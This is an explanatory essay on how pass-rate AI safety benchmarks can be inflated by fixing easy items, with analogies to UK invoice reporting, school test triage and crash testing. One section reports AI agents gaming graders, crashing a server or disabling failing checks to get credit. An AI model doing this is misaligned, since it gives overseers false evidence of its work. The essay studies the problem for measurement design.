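# How AI safety benchmark scores can be inflated by effort on easy test items

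## How a percentage can rise while the hard cases stay unsolved

An AI safety benchmark is a fixed set of prompts for checking whether a model behaves safely. Most of the prompts are designed to draw out something the model should withhold, such as steps for making a weapon or working malware. A judge marks each answer, and the model's score is the percentage that pass. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) say in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* that these scores shape checks before release, procurement guidelines and the documents that developers publish with their models.

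HarmBench, a 2024 benchmark, has a fairly typical mix of items. About half of its 400 items are direct harmful requests, a quarter place the request inside a longer scenario, and a quarter ask for copyrighted text. Depending on the benchmark, the judge may be a simple search for certain phrases, a trained classifier, or a second language model that grades the answer. When a model passes by declining a harmful request, the score is called a refusal rate, and the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer is called the attack success rate. A few benchmarks instead use prompts that only sound dangerous, so a model passes by answering, and a refusal is counted as an over-refusal.

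In HELM Safety, a public suite that includes HarmBench, two language models grade each answer on a five-point scale, and researchers must then decide which grades count as a pass. Stewart and colleagues passed an answer only if both models gave it full marks. By that rule, the average pass rate on HarmBench was 67%.

A safety score like 67% counts every prompt equally, so helping with a nerve agent lowers it no more than helping with a rude letter. Scoring safety this way is normal. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 166 of them (79%) relied mainly or wholly on pass-fail proportions, which ignore severity. A developer can therefore raise the score by fixing whatever is easiest to fix and leaving the dangerous items as they were, a practice referred to here as selective effort.

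Arithmetic is enough to tell whether a score could rise while the hard cases stay unsolved. Finding out whether a particular score did so usually takes item-by-item results. Those results alone can't show whether anyone intended it.

### Counting the items and weighing them

Number the items from 1 to $n$. Let $z_i$ be 1 if the model passes item $i$ and 0 if it fails, and let $w_i$ be a weight that expresses how much the item matters. The count-based score $C$ and the value-weighted score $W$ are

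$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i z_i, \qquad W = \frac{\sum_i w_i z_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

The weight can be a sum of money, a severity grade or an estimate of how often a situation comes up in real use. The choice between $C$ and $W$ also arises outside AI, for instance in the UK rules on reporting late invoices, where one can count the invoices or add up their values. Counting is itself a choice of weights, because it sets every $w_i$ to 1. A request that appears in several near-copies then gets several times the weight of a request that appears once. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) make the same complaint in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* about unweighted averages of whole benchmarks, which give extra weight to behaviours that several similar benchmarks test.

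In a hypothetical test of 100 items, 80 are easy and have weight 1, and 20 are hard and have weight 10, because a failure on one of them would do ten times the harm. The total weight is 80 + 200 = 280. A model passes 56 of the easy items and 6 of the hard ones, so it scores 62% by count. By weight, it scores 56 + 60 = 116 out of 280, or 41.4%.

The developer now has money for one more round of work, enough to fix either the 24 easy items that still fail or 6 of the 14 hard ones.

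| State of the model | Easy passed (of 80) | Hard passed (of 20) | Count-based score | Value-weighted score | Weighted minus count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 56 | 6 | 62% | 41.4% | −20.6 points |
| After fixing 24 easy items | 80 | 6 | 86% | 50.0% | −36.0 points |
| After fixing 6 hard items | 56 | 12 | 68% | 62.9% | −5.1 points |

With the same model and budget, which items a developer fixes to get the best score depends on the scoring method. Fixing the easy items adds 24 points to a count-based score, while fixing the hard ones adds 6. Under value-weighted scoring, fixing the easy items adds 8.6 points and fixing the hard ones adds 21.4.

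After the easy fixes, the model fails 14 items, all of them dangerous, and it failed the same number of dangerous items before. The 86% score is accurate, and each of the 24 new passes is a real improvement, but the score doesn't measure how much of the danger is gone. On these weights, that figure is 50%.

The reversal also depends on what the fixes cost. Here a hard fix costs four times as much as an easy one, but a hard item has ten times the weight, so money spent on hard items raises the weighted score more. If hard items had weight 3 instead, the easy fixes would raise the weighted score to 70% and the hard fixes would raise it to only 65.7%, so a developer following the weighted score would still choose the easy items. At weight 4 the two options tie. Weighting changes the developer's choice only when the ratio of weights is larger than the ratio of costs.

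### The gap is a covariance

The last column of the table has a compact explanation. Write a bar for a plain average over the items, so that $\bar z$ is the count-based score, and divide the top and bottom of $W$ by $n$. Then

$$W - C = \frac{\overline{wz}}{\bar w} - \bar z = \frac{\overline{wz} - \bar w\,\bar z}{\bar w} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w}.$$

The population covariance, which divides by $n$ rather than $n-1$, is positive when the model tends to pass the heavy items and negative when it tends to fail them. After the model's 24 easy fixes, the mean weight is 2.8, the mean of $w_i z_i$ is 140/100 = 1.4, and the covariance is 1.4 − 2.8 × 0.86 = −1.008. Dividing by 2.8 gives −0.36, which is 50% minus 86%.

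This identity is old, and several fields have their own version. In evolutionary biology it is the selection term of the Price equation, which *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (Frank, 2012) derives. If $w$ is the fitness of a type and $z$ is a trait, the covariance of $w$ and $z$ divided by mean fitness is the change in the average trait due to selection. Economists use the identity to decompose an industry's productivity. *Dynamic Olley-Pakes productivity decomposition with entry and exit* (Melitz and Polanec, 2015) writes the share-weighted average productivity of firms as the unweighted mean plus a covariance between market share and productivity. With $n$ firms the mean share is $1/n$, so dividing the covariance by the mean share only cancels the factor of $1/n$ in the covariance.

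Economists mostly apply their version to changes over time, and it also works well for comparing successive versions of a model. The change in the weighted score equals the change in the count-based score plus the change in the gap. This gives 8.6 = 24 − 15.4 for the easy fixes and 21.4 = 6 + 15.4 for the hard fixes. An outsider with item-level results for two versions and an agreed set of weights could use this equation to work out how much of a headline gain came from items that matter little.

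With two groups of items, the gap is the hard items' pass rate minus the easy items' pass rate, multiplied by a constant. The constant is the hard items' share of the weight (200/280) minus their share of the count (20/100), or about 0.514. After the easy fixes, the pass rates are 30% for hard items and 100% for easy ones, so the gap is again 0.514 × (−0.7), or about −0.36. If the hard items' share of the weight equals their share of the count, the constant is zero and the two scores agree whatever the developer does.

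Suppose half of the easy items and half of the hard ones have weight 10, and the model's passes, old and new, are spread in the same proportion. The total weight is 550. The model has 473 points (86%) after the easy fixes and 374 (68%) after the hard fixes, exactly matching the count-based scores. Readers therefore can't detect the selective effort from the weighted score. If the heavy weights fall on the easy items instead, the easy fixes raise the weighted score to 98%, above the count-based score, which is reasonable because the easy items are then also the important ones.

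Weighting therefore exposes selective effort only when the items with more weight are also the harder ones. Whether they are has to be checked for each AI safety test, because the most dangerous requests aren't always the hardest for a developer to deal with. For example, a blunt request for a nerve agent recipe is about as dangerous as requests get, but most current models refuse it.

A negative gap can also arise without anyone targeting easy items. The model in the example had a gap of −20.6 points before anyone chose which items to fix, because it failed hard items more often. The gap can also widen if general training fixes the easy failures sooner. Critics of the Price equation call it a tautology, and Frank agrees that it is a mathematical equivalence, but he defends it as a way of separating one part of a change from the rest. The scoring version is similarly limited, since it measures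 how far a count overstates the value-weighted result but does not identify the cause.

### Two meanings of "easy"

In the example, "easy" meant cheap to fix. People who analyse tests normally mean something else by the word, namely that most test-takers pass.

For a developer with a budget, an easy item is one that is cheap to improve. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) models this as a simple game. A benchmark designer publishes a weight $v_j$ for each item, and a lab then allocates effort according to how much it raises the published score. In the simplest case, where each kind of work improves one item, the improvement on item $j$ is $x_j v_j$. Here $x_j$ is the item's "improvability", which is large if work on the item is cheap and productive. A count-based score gives every item the same $v_j$, so improvements are proportional to $x_j$,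 regardless of how much society values each item. The model derives selective effort without assuming bad faith by the lab.

They also derive the weight that a designer ought to publish. For a single item it is

$$v^* = \frac{x\,w}{x + r s},$$

where $w$ is the item's value to society, $s$ is the random variation in the result for a given amount of work, and $r$ is the lab's dislike of risk. With no random variation this is just $v^* = w$. Cheapness, in other words, is no reason to mark an item down. If the weights match true value, the lab will set value against cost by itself, which is what the designer wants. Noise changes this somewhat: an item that is both noisy and expensive to move gets less than its full value, because weight on it mostly adds to the lab's risk.

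Haupt and colleagues then estimated costs on real items, using a family of small language models that had received different amounts of each kind of training. The cheapest way to improve was supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) for half of the items, reinforcement learning for a third, and more pretraining for only 14%. They infer that weighting items equally would steer labs toward the items that fine-tuning can improve. However, the items tested knowledge and reasoning rather than safety, and the value weights, which came from surveys of workers, left safety out. The study is decent evidence that the cheapest way to improve differs from item to item, but it does not show that any lab acts on this difference.

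The other meaning of "easy", passed by most systems, has a standard statistical treatment called item response theory. It starts from the full table of which model passed which item and estimates an ability for each model together with the properties of each item. In the two-parameter version, which Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted to eight safety benchmarks and 192 models, the probability that model $m$ passes item $j$ is

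$$P(x_{mj}=1) = \sigma\big(a_j(\theta_m - b_j)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Here $x_{mj}$ is 1 for a pass, and $\theta_m$ is the model's ability, which on a refusal test means its tendency to refuse. The difficulty $b_j$ is the ability at which a model has an even chance of passing, and the discrimination $a_j$ measures how sharply the chance changes around that point. If two items both have discrimination 1, a model with ability 0 passes the one with difficulty −3 about 95% of the time and the one with difficulty 1 about 27% of the time. If the second item's discrimination were 3, the model's chance of passing it would drop to about 5%, because the chance would fall faster as ability drops below the item's difficulty. Person-fit statistics use the same fitted probabilities to flag a model whose pattern of passes and failures is improbable for its ability.

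An item's difficulty in this sense depends on which models took the test. Three of the prompt sets in HELM Safety have average pass rates between 92% and 94%. Stewart and colleagues found too little variation in them to model item by item, but note that these sets may still measure weaker models well. If every model passes an item, the data put no lower limit on its difficulty, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed such items before fitting their statistical model. Their analysis is meant to rank items by difficulty, but it therefore leaves out the easiest ones, which help raise every model's percentage.

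The test items that most models fail are often difficult to fix, but not always. Nearly every model may fail some odd category of request only because no developer has worked on it, and a few hundred training examples might fix that. Those items would count as hard under item response theory, even though a developer could use them to raise a model's score with little effort. Conversely, an item that most models pass can be difficult to fix in one particular model if the fix also makes it refuse harmless requests.

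Familiarity is different from both meanings. An item is familiar if the model met its text, wording or type in training, however hard the underlying request may be. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) warns that an influential benchmark may come to measure familiarity with its own structure instead of the quality it was built to measure. Its example is a model that refuses a harmful request in one formulation but complies after a minor reframing. Pass rates alone cannot distinguish familiar items from easy ones. If every developer trains on the same public prompts, every model passes them, and their estimated difficulty falls just as it would if they had always been easy. Telling the two apart requires a reworded or unseen version of the item.

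### Goodhart's law and faulty graders

Selective effort is an instance of Goodhart's law, popularly stated as "a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target". The economist Charles Goodhart originally observed, in 1975, that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse when governments used them for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists at least four mechanisms behind the law. The mildest is that a measure never tracks the real goal perfectly, so choosing by the measure gives somewhat less of the goal than expected. A more serious one is that hard optimisation pushes a system outside the range where the measure and the goal were related. The 100-item test could show either. Among models that nobody tuned to the test, a higher score probably does go with fewer dangerous failures, but that relationship no longer holds once a developer works through the easy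 items one by one.

The law also covers other ways to raise a score. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) applies it to AI benchmarks and names training on public data that contains the test items, reporting results selectively, and tuning a model to its raters' tastes. A developer can do any of these without considering which items are easy and which are dangerous.

Another practice, exploiting a faulty grader, looks much closer to selective effort, and press coverage tends to treat the two as the same. In 2025, Hamin and Edelman, writing for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates AI models, reported on a search of the Center's own test records for cheating by AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out a task. They separate "solution contamination", where the model finds the answer somewhere it should not have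 looked, from "grader gaming", where it exploits a gap in the automatic scoring. In one internal test of hacking skill, agents were supposed to exploit a specific software flaw, but in at least 4.8% of the records they got credit by crashing the server with a flood of traffic instead. On a well-known coding test, agents in at least 0.2% of the records passed by disabling the checks that would have failed them.

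Those low rates describe what models happened to do, not what a deliberate exploit could achieve. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) obtained near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular agent benchmarks without solving any tasks (*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*).

When a developer concentrates on easy items, every pass is earned and the grader works as intended, but the total doesn't show that the hard items remain unsolved. When a model games the grader, the passes themselves are false. The two problems need different remedies. Repairing the grader doesn't address selective effort, such as fixing 24 easy items and no hard ones. Weighting the items can't reveal a gamed grader, because a model that games it on every item scores 100% with or without weights, and the covariance between weight and passing is exactly zero.

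## Late invoices in the United Kingdom: counting by number and by value

Since 2017, large companies in the United Kingdom have had to publish, twice a year, the share of their invoices that they pay late. For most of that time, the share was based only on the number of invoices, so a late bill for £200 counted as much as one for £200,000. Small businesses suspected that some customers took advantage of this, and the government later added a second figure based on the invoices' value. Official statistics now give both figures, so outsiders can partly check the suspicion.

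The reporting rules go back to a 2013 government paper on late payment. Suppliers who replied to it complained that they couldn't tell, before signing a contract, whether a customer paid on time. According to the UK government's *Payment and Cashflow Review* (2023), the duty that followed covered companies that exceeded two of three thresholds: £36 million in turnover, £18 million in balance sheet total and 250 employees. Each company had to publish its average time to pay and the share of invoices it didn't pay by the agreed date. It also had to publish the shares it paid within 30 days, in 31 to 60 days and later, and knowingly publishing a false report is a crime.

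The Department for Business and Trade's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Reporting on Payment Practices and Performance (Amendment) Regulations* (2024) estimates that about 10,000 companies fell under the duty, and describes payment performance as a growing reputational concern for company boards. Campaigners and trade bodies turned the reports into league tables. From April 2025, suppliers that took longer than 45 days to pay also could not bid for public contracts worth over £5 million, under a policy set out in the UK government's *Payment and cash flow review report* (2023). Companies thus had reputational and financial reasons to improve their published numbers, but those numbers did not indicate which invoices to start with.

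### Why a company might pay small invoices first

A hypothetical company has 90 invoices of £1,000 to pay and 10 of £100,000. Paying late lets it keep the cash for longer, and keeping £100,000 for an extra month is worth a hundred times as much as keeping £1,000. If it pays every small invoice on time and every large one late, it reports that 10% of its invoices were late, even though those invoices made up 92% of the total value.

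The UK government accepted in its review that reporting invoices only by number "may have incentivised companies to prioritise settling large numbers of low-value invoices", but it gave no figures for how often this happened. According to the *Government response to the Amendments to the Payment Practices and Performance Regulations* (2023), the suspicion came mainly from small businesses, which worried that large customers could lower their average payment time by paying the smallest invoices quickly while leaving larger ones unpaid. Of 133 respondents, 120 supported reporting invoices by value as well and 10 opposed it. The responses strongly support measuring the practice, but most respondents spoke for small businesses and were describing what a customer might do.

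A company could also lower its percentage of late invoices by splitting a large payment into several small, fast ones. A company with five punctual invoices and five late ones reports 50% late. If it splits one of the punctual invoices into ten, it has 14 punctual and 5 late and reports 26% late, although no supplier is paid sooner and the late share by value is unchanged.

The 2024 amendment kept the invoice counts and required companies to report the value of invoices as well. The value figure gives companies no reason to pay small invoices first, because an invoice a hundred times larger ties up a hundred times as much cash and counts a hundred times as much.

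Someone has to check and approve each invoice whatever its size, so a company short of accounts staff time improves its value figure fastest by dealing with the largest invoices. Some respondents to the consultation expected companies to do this at the expense of small suppliers. The UK government replied that companies would have to do well on both measures because the two would run together, and it promised to monitor the effect.

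### What the first official figures can show

The first official statistics came out in July 2026. BCIS, a firm that sells construction cost data, reports them in *Large construction firms paid one in seven invoices late in 2025* (2026). Large businesses paid 15% of invoices late by number and 14% by value in 2025. In construction, the figures were 14% and 13%. If large companies generally paid small invoices first and held back the big ones, the figure by value should be well above the figure by number. It is one percentage point lower, as one would expect if lateness had almost no covariance with invoice size.

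That is decent evidence against a large, general distortion in 2025, but weak evidence about any single company. The Department for Business and Trade's *Large businesses' payment practices and performance statistics* (2026) explains that both figures are medians of the late shares in individual companies' reports, so a report covering £20 million of payments counts as much as one covering £2 billion. The 15% is therefore the late share in a typical report, although BCIS and others describe it as a share of all invoices.

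The two medians can also be close when the two rates differ widely within individual companies. Suppose five companies pay 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 25% of their invoices late by number and, in the same order, 30%, 14%, 5%, 10% and 40% by value. The medians are 15% and 14%, matching the official ones, yet the first company pays only 5% of its invoices late by number and 30% by value. The median of the gaps within each company would be more informative than the gap between the two medians.

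Errors are another problem, since nobody audits the reports. The department discards a report if the total value paid is zero or if the late value is larger than the total. The second rule excludes filings like the one from City Plumbing Supplies Holdings (2025), a plumbing merchant that reported £1.30 billion of late payments in a half-year when it paid suppliers £831 million.

Neither rule catches the filing of UK Finance (2026), a trade body for banks. It reported that 27% of its payments in the second half of 2025 missed the agreed date, but that their total value was £0. Its longest agreed term was 30 days, and it also took more than 30 days to pay 27% of its invoices. Those invoices were worth £4.9 million, or 30% of the total value paid, so the true late share by value was probably about 30%. False zeros like this can lower the median by value, so 14% may be a little too low.

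Companies that ignore the reporting duty are missing from the statistics. Enterprise Nation's *Quarter of invoices paid late by large UK businesses* cites research by the campaign group Good Business Pays, which found in 2023 that only about 5,000 of roughly 11,000 covered organisations were reporting. The department expects compliance to improve as enforcement continues, but warns that the statistics could be skewed if the missing companies have worse payment records than the rest.

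Official figures by value also begin only in 2025, too late to test the original suspicion. By number, the share of invoices paid late fell from 25% in 2018 to 15% in 2025. The Small Business Commissioner, an official who takes up small firms' complaints about late payment, credits a "conscious effort" by businesses. That may be right, but nobody can tell from the official figures how much of the fall came from small invoices in the years when companies published only counts. By 2025 companies knew that values would be public too, so any that had favoured small invoices had a reason to stop.

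### Companies whose two figures diverge

The individual reports are public, and some show the pattern that critics feared. The construction company Costain (2026) missed the agreed date on 18% of its invoices in the first half of 2026. The late payments came to £62.3 million, against £256.5 million paid in the period, which makes 24.3% by value. (The division is approximate, because the first sum covers payments that fell due in the period and the second covers payments made in it.)

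Late invoices made up 18% of Costain's invoices by number and 24.3% by value, so the average late invoice was 24.3/18 = 1.35 times the size of the average Costain invoice. The average invoice paid on time was 75.7/82 = 0.92 times the overall average, so late invoices were nearly one and a half times as large as punctual ones on average. The difference is greater between invoices paid within 30 days and those paid later. Costain paid 78% of its invoices within 30 days, but these made up only 56% of the total value, so the slower ones were almost three times as large on average.

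Costain's contracts may account for much of this. Its agreed terms run from 7 days for some rental invoices to 60 days, and if the rental invoices are mostly small, it will pay small invoices quickly without anyone considering the statistics. The office fit-out company Morgan Lovell (2026) has an even wider gap in payment speed. It says that its longest terms follow those of its clients, and that it doesn't vary terms by the size of the contract or the supplier.

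Other companies differ in other ways. Leviat (2026) makes fixings for the building trade, News UK (2026) publishes newspapers, Heygates (2025) mills flour, and M & J Evans Construction (2026) does groundwork for housebuilders.

| Company and period | Late, by number | Late, by value | Paid within 30 days, by number | Paid within 30 days, by value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costain, January–June 2026 | 18% | 24% | 78% | 56% |
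| Morgan Lovell, January–June 2026 | 8% | 12% | 86% | 47% |
| Leviat, July–December 2025 | 18% | 30% | 25% | 44% |
| News UK, January–June 2026 | 37% | 22% | 44% | 60% |
| Heygates, March–September 2025 | 17% | 8% | 65% | 74% |
| M & J Evans Construction, July–December 2025 | 4% | 3% | 24% | 65% |

Leviat has the widest gap in the direction that would suggest a company was paying small invoices first, with late invoices almost twice as large as its punctual ones. But the 25% of invoices it paid within 30 days made up 44% of the money it paid, so its fastest-paid invoices were also large, which would not happen if it were working through small invoices first. Leviat blames most of its late payments on the time it takes to resolve queries. Someone who saw only its late shares by number and by value could easily have taken them for a sign of manipulation.

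Another weakness of late-payment figures is that they depend on the terms in the contract. M & J Evans Construction took more than 30 days to pay three quarters of its invoices but was late with only 4%, because its standard terms for suppliers allow 63 days from the end of the month of the invoice. News UK reported that it had lengthened its terms from 35 to 60 days for some larger suppliers. By lengthening its terms, a company can lower the share of its invoices paid late, by number and by value, without paying anybody sooner, much as a tester can raise a pass rate by lowering the pass mark.

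These six companies show that differences at individual companies can be large, in both directions, even when the national medians differ only modestly. They are not a random sample, so we can't tell from them which pattern is more common.

### How weighting by value can hide small suppliers

At News UK and Heygates, the average late invoice was less than half the size of the average punctual one. Critics of the count-based figure had feared the opposite. As the UK government pointed out in its response to the consultation, small businesses tend to send smaller invoices, so small suppliers may be the ones that companies like these pay late.

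A value-weighted score would barely reflect this. If the hypothetical company with 100 invoices pays its ten large ones on time and all 90 small ones late, only 8% of the money is late. The company looks better by value than the typical large business in the official statistics, even though 90 suppliers may be waiting. The problem is obvious in a plain count, where 90% of the invoices are late.

An invoice's value in pounds is a poor measure of the harm done by late payment. A late £1,000 may stop a sole trader from paying a bill, while a large contractor might barely notice a late £100,000. The UK government notes that late payment is particularly damaging to start-ups and the smallest businesses, for whom cash flow is critical. Weighting invoices by harm would therefore mean giving some small invoices more weight than their value in pounds would give them.

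The same can happen in an AI safety test that weights failures by severity. A developer could raise the score by fixing a few severe failures and leaving many minor ones, even if the minor ones do more harm in total because they occur far more often. Publishing the count beside the value, as the UK does, reveals both of the hypothetical company's strategies. The company reports 10% of its invoices late by number and 92% by value if it pays the small ones first, and 90% and 8% if it pays the large ones first.

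### Australia's measure of the slowest payments

Neither British late figure distinguishes an invoice that is a day late from one that is six months late. Australia, which makes large businesses report how they pay small suppliers, also publishes a 95th-percentile payment time, the number of days a business takes to pay 95% of its invoices. The average of this measure across industries fell to 55 days in the second half of 2025, according to the Payment Times Reporting Regulator's *Regulator's Update* (2026). Businesses paid 69.8% of invoices within 30 days, up 6.6 percentage points since the scheme began.

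A company can't lower its 95th percentile payment time by speeding up invoices it already pays quickly. Suppose it pays 90 invoices in 20 days and 10 in 80 days. Its average is 26 days and its 95th percentile is 80. If it starts paying the 90 quick ones in 10 days, the average drops to 17 days, but the 95th percentile stays at 80 unless it also pays some of the slow ones sooner.

The company can cut the 95th percentile from 80 days to 20 by paying just five of the ten slow invoices in 20 days, however long the other five suppliers wait. Each invoice counts once in the ranking, whatever its value, so the cheapest way to do this is to choose the five smallest.

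## School pass rates and car crash tests: effort that followed the score

The British late-payment figures by value came too late to show whether companies changed the order in which they paid their bills, but American school records are better. Chicago was already testing its pupils when new rules attached consequences to the results, so researchers could compare children taught before a rule with similar children taught after it. In car crash tests, a laboratory can compare the two sides of a car by buying a second copy and hitting the side that it doesn't normally test.

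### Teaching the pupils near the pass mark

The No Child Left Behind Act, a US federal law that came into force in 2002, required states to test pupils in reading and mathematics. Under the law, states judged schools largely by the share of pupils who reached a standard called "proficient", and schools that kept falling short faced penalties. Each pupil was in effect a test item with a weight of 1, and the school's result was a count-based score.

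Suppose a class of 20 pupils takes a test with a pass mark of 60. Without extra help, ten would score 75, five would score 56 and five would score 40. The teacher has 20 spare hours, and each hour adds one point to one pupil's score.

| How the teacher spends the 20 hours | Pass rate (50% without them) | Rise in the class average |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours on each pupil at 56 | 75% | 1 point |
| 20 hours on one pupil at 40 | 55% | 1 point |
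| 4 hours on each pupil at 40 | 50% | 1 point |
| 2 hours on each pupil at 75 | 50% | 1 point |

In this example, an hour of teaching helps every pupil equally, so the class average rises by the same amount whoever gets the help. The five pupils at 56 are the quickest to move from failing to passing only because of where the pass mark is. If it were 44, the quickest would be the five at 40.

Critics of the Act predicted that schools would neglect both the pupils far below the passing mark and those safely above it, which they called educational triage. Neal and Schanzenbach (2010) tested this prediction in Chicago in *Left Behind by Design*. They compared fifth-graders who took the state test in 2002, when it first counted under the Act, with fifth-graders who took it a year earlier, when much less depended on it. They used the earlier cohort to estimate how a child with a given third-grade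 score would normally do in fifth grade, then checked which children in the later cohort scored above that estimate.

Pupils in the middle of the range made notable gains in reading and mathematics, but the weakest pupils did not. Neal and Schanzenbach found the same pattern after Chicago introduced similar rules of its own in 1996.

The study measured test scores, not how teachers spent their time, so other explanations are possible. The weakest pupils might have gained little from any reform, for example if schools taught everyone harder but only children with a certain grounding could follow. But the proficiency requirements were stricter in some grades and years than in others, and by comparing these the authors concluded that teachers shifted attention towards pupils near whichever standard applied. That result is harder to explain if weak pupils couldn't benefit, because moving the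 pass mark would then make little difference to who gained.

### Where researchers found less triage

Studies of other places mostly did not find that schools abandoned their weakest pupils. Vanderbilt University's *Study finds schools don't target nearly proficient students* (2007) describes an analysis by Matthew Springer, who used mathematics scores from a state where more than 90% of pupils took the same tests each autumn and spring. If schools had practised triage, pupils near the threshold should have gained most, and those further away in either direction should have lost ground. Springer said the actual gains and losses were quite different. But his data covered only the first three years after the state's accountability programme became law, so he couldn't compare pupils before and after it, as the Chicago study did.

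*Status vs. Growth* followed individual pupils in North Carolina over ten years and compared two kinds of pressure on schools, one based on how many pupils reached the standard and the other on how much pupils improved. Pupils below the standard gained under both, more clearly in mathematics than in reading. The study found little or no sign that schools ignored the pupils furthest behind, even when only the pass rate mattered.

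The most direct challenge comes from *Has NCLB Encouraged Educational Triage?* (Ballou and Springer, 2017). States had some freedom to decide which grades would count while they phased in the Act, so the same grade could be low-stakes one year and high-stakes the next. Ballou and Springer compared mathematics scores before and after that change. They generally found no evidence that pupils near the standard gained at the expense of much weaker ones. They found some signs that the strongest pupils did worse as a result, but these were inconsistent.

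The Chicago result is still credible, partly because it appeared after two separate reforms, but schools elsewhere didn't all respond the same way. One plausible reason is that the weakest pupils were further from the standard in some places than in others. A school can't raise its pass rate by helping a pupil who has no realistic chance of passing this year, but it has good reason to help a weak pupil who could pass. Where a state sets a low standard, or has few pupils far behind, the same rule may lead schools to help almost everyone below the standard. Knowing only that a school or an AI developer is scored on how many pupils or test items pass therefore isn't enough to infer which ones it neglected.

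### Paying for every pupil's progress

A school system could replace the pass mark with average scores. In the class of 20, the teacher would then have no reason to prefer the pupils at 56. But if an hour of teaching added two points for a strong pupil and only one for a weak pupil, the teacher would have a reason to prefer the strong pupils. The size of a point would also depend on how the testers built their scale.

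Barlevy and Neal (2012), in *Pay for Percentile*, propose paying teachers by rank. The scheme places each pupil in a comparison set of pupils elsewhere who started the year at a similar level. At the end of the year, it ranks the pupils in each set by their new scores, and a teacher's pay depends on the average rank of their own pupils. In symbols, if teacher $t$ has $N$ pupils, $y_i$ is pupil $i$'s final score and $S_i$ is that pupil's comparison set, the teacher's result is

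$$R_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\#\{k \in S_i : y_k < y_i\}}{|S_i|}.$$

The fraction is the share of comparable pupils whom pupil $i$ has overtaken. Suppose a very weak pupil moves from the 50th to the 60th percentile among children who started equally far behind. In a class of 20, that raises the teacher's result by half a percentile point, as does the same move by a top pupil among other top pupils. The teacher therefore benefits from any pupil's progress, however far behind or ahead that pupil started.

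Barlevy and Neal prove that under certain conditions, teachers then give each pupil the amount of effort that is best for society. But if the weakest pupils' scores were mostly noise, for example, extra teaching would hardly change their ranks, and a teacher would again earn more by working with other children.

Because ranks depend only on the order of scores, the authorities can also write a completely new test each year without working out how its scale relates to the old one. Teachers then gain nothing by drilling pupils in the format of last year's questions. But ranks can't show whether pupils as a whole are improving, because a pupil can rise only by overtaking another. Barlevy and Neal therefore suggest tracking the general trend with a separate test that has no rewards attached.

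*Pay by Design* reports a randomised trial of the scheme in 216 schools in western China. The trial paid teachers by their class's average score at the end of the year, by its average gain over the year, or by percentile. Pupils did best under pay for percentile, with gains across the range of achievement within each class. Higher scores came with changes in the intensity of teaching, which is some evidence on effort as well as results. The trial is good evidence that the details of a scoring rule affect what teachers do. But none of the three payment methods rewarded teachers for the number of pupils above a pass mark, so the trial didn't measure what happens when a school system replaces a pass rate with ranks.

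### Crash tests on the driver's side

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by car insurers, rates new cars as good, acceptable, marginal or poor. In 2012 it introduced the "small overlap" test, in which a car travelling at 40 mph hits a barrier with only a quarter of its front, as if one corner had struck a tree. The impact misses most of the structure that normally absorbs a frontal crash. About 10% of the first vehicles tested got a good rating, and 40% got a poor one, according to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023).

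IIHS ran the test only on the driver's side. Carmakers responded quickly. By mid-2016, 13 of them had changed the structure of 97 vehicles (IIHS, *Small overlap gap*, 2016), and nearly three quarters of those vehicles then earned a good rating.

Engineers at the institute had noticed cars with extra reinforcement only on the left. An IIHS spokesman told Mays, in *Driver, Passenger May Not Get Same Crash Protection*, that a car designed before 2012 might be years from a full redesign, and that strengthening one side was an easier and faster way to improve it. Mays asked the major carmakers whether they had done this. Honda said both sides of its cars offered the same protection, and Hyundai said it aimed for equivalent performance even where the designs differed. Toyota declined to comment because the information was proprietary, and Nissan didn't respond.

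For the 2016 study, IIHS bought seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings and crashed them on the passenger's side. Only one would have earned a good rating there.

| Vehicle | Passenger-side result | Appearance of the two sides | Intrusion into the cabin, compared with the driver-side test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Symmetrical | Slightly more |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Acceptable | Symmetrical | Almost the same |
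| 2015 Honda CR-V | Acceptable | Symmetrical | Slightly more |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Acceptable | Symmetrical | Substantially more |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | Marginal | Symmetrical | Substantially more |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Marginal | Asymmetrical | 10 inches more |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Poor | Asymmetrical | 13 inches more |

*Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses* (Mueller and Nolan, 2016) attributes the different results on the two sides mainly to intrusion, which is how far the crash pushes the structure into the space where people sit. The Rogue's door hinge pillar tore off completely. The RAV4's door opened, so in a real crash the passenger could be thrown out.

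The Forester and the CX-5 are perhaps more worrying, because they looked the same on both sides even after engineers removed the bumper covers. IIHS thinks their makers probably used stronger or slightly thicker material on the driver's side, and it concluded that inspecting cars wasn't enough.

The two sides of a car can perform differently for reasons other than a one-sided fix. The parts that hold the steering wheel and pedals also brace the driver's footwell, and two identical cars never crash in exactly the same way. IIHS says the small differences in the Tucson and the CR-V could be normal variation. Disappointing results can also have other causes. The Encore missed a good rating only because the driver dummy's head slid between the two front airbags.

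An older test makes these explanations less convincing for the RAV4. In the "moderate overlap" test, the barrier covers 40% of the car's front. IIHS runs this test on the driver's side too, but countries where people drive on the left run versions that hit the other side. A carmaker that sells one design worldwide therefore has a reason to make both sides strong. When IIHS tried a moderate overlap crash on the passenger's side of a CR-V and a RAV4, both would have earned a good rating. The RAV4's passenger side thus did well in the crash that some countries test on that side, but poorly in the one that nobody tested there. IIHS checked only two cars, and the moderate overlap crash is easier to survive, but the result is what one would expect if carmakers decided where to add reinforcement based on the tests.

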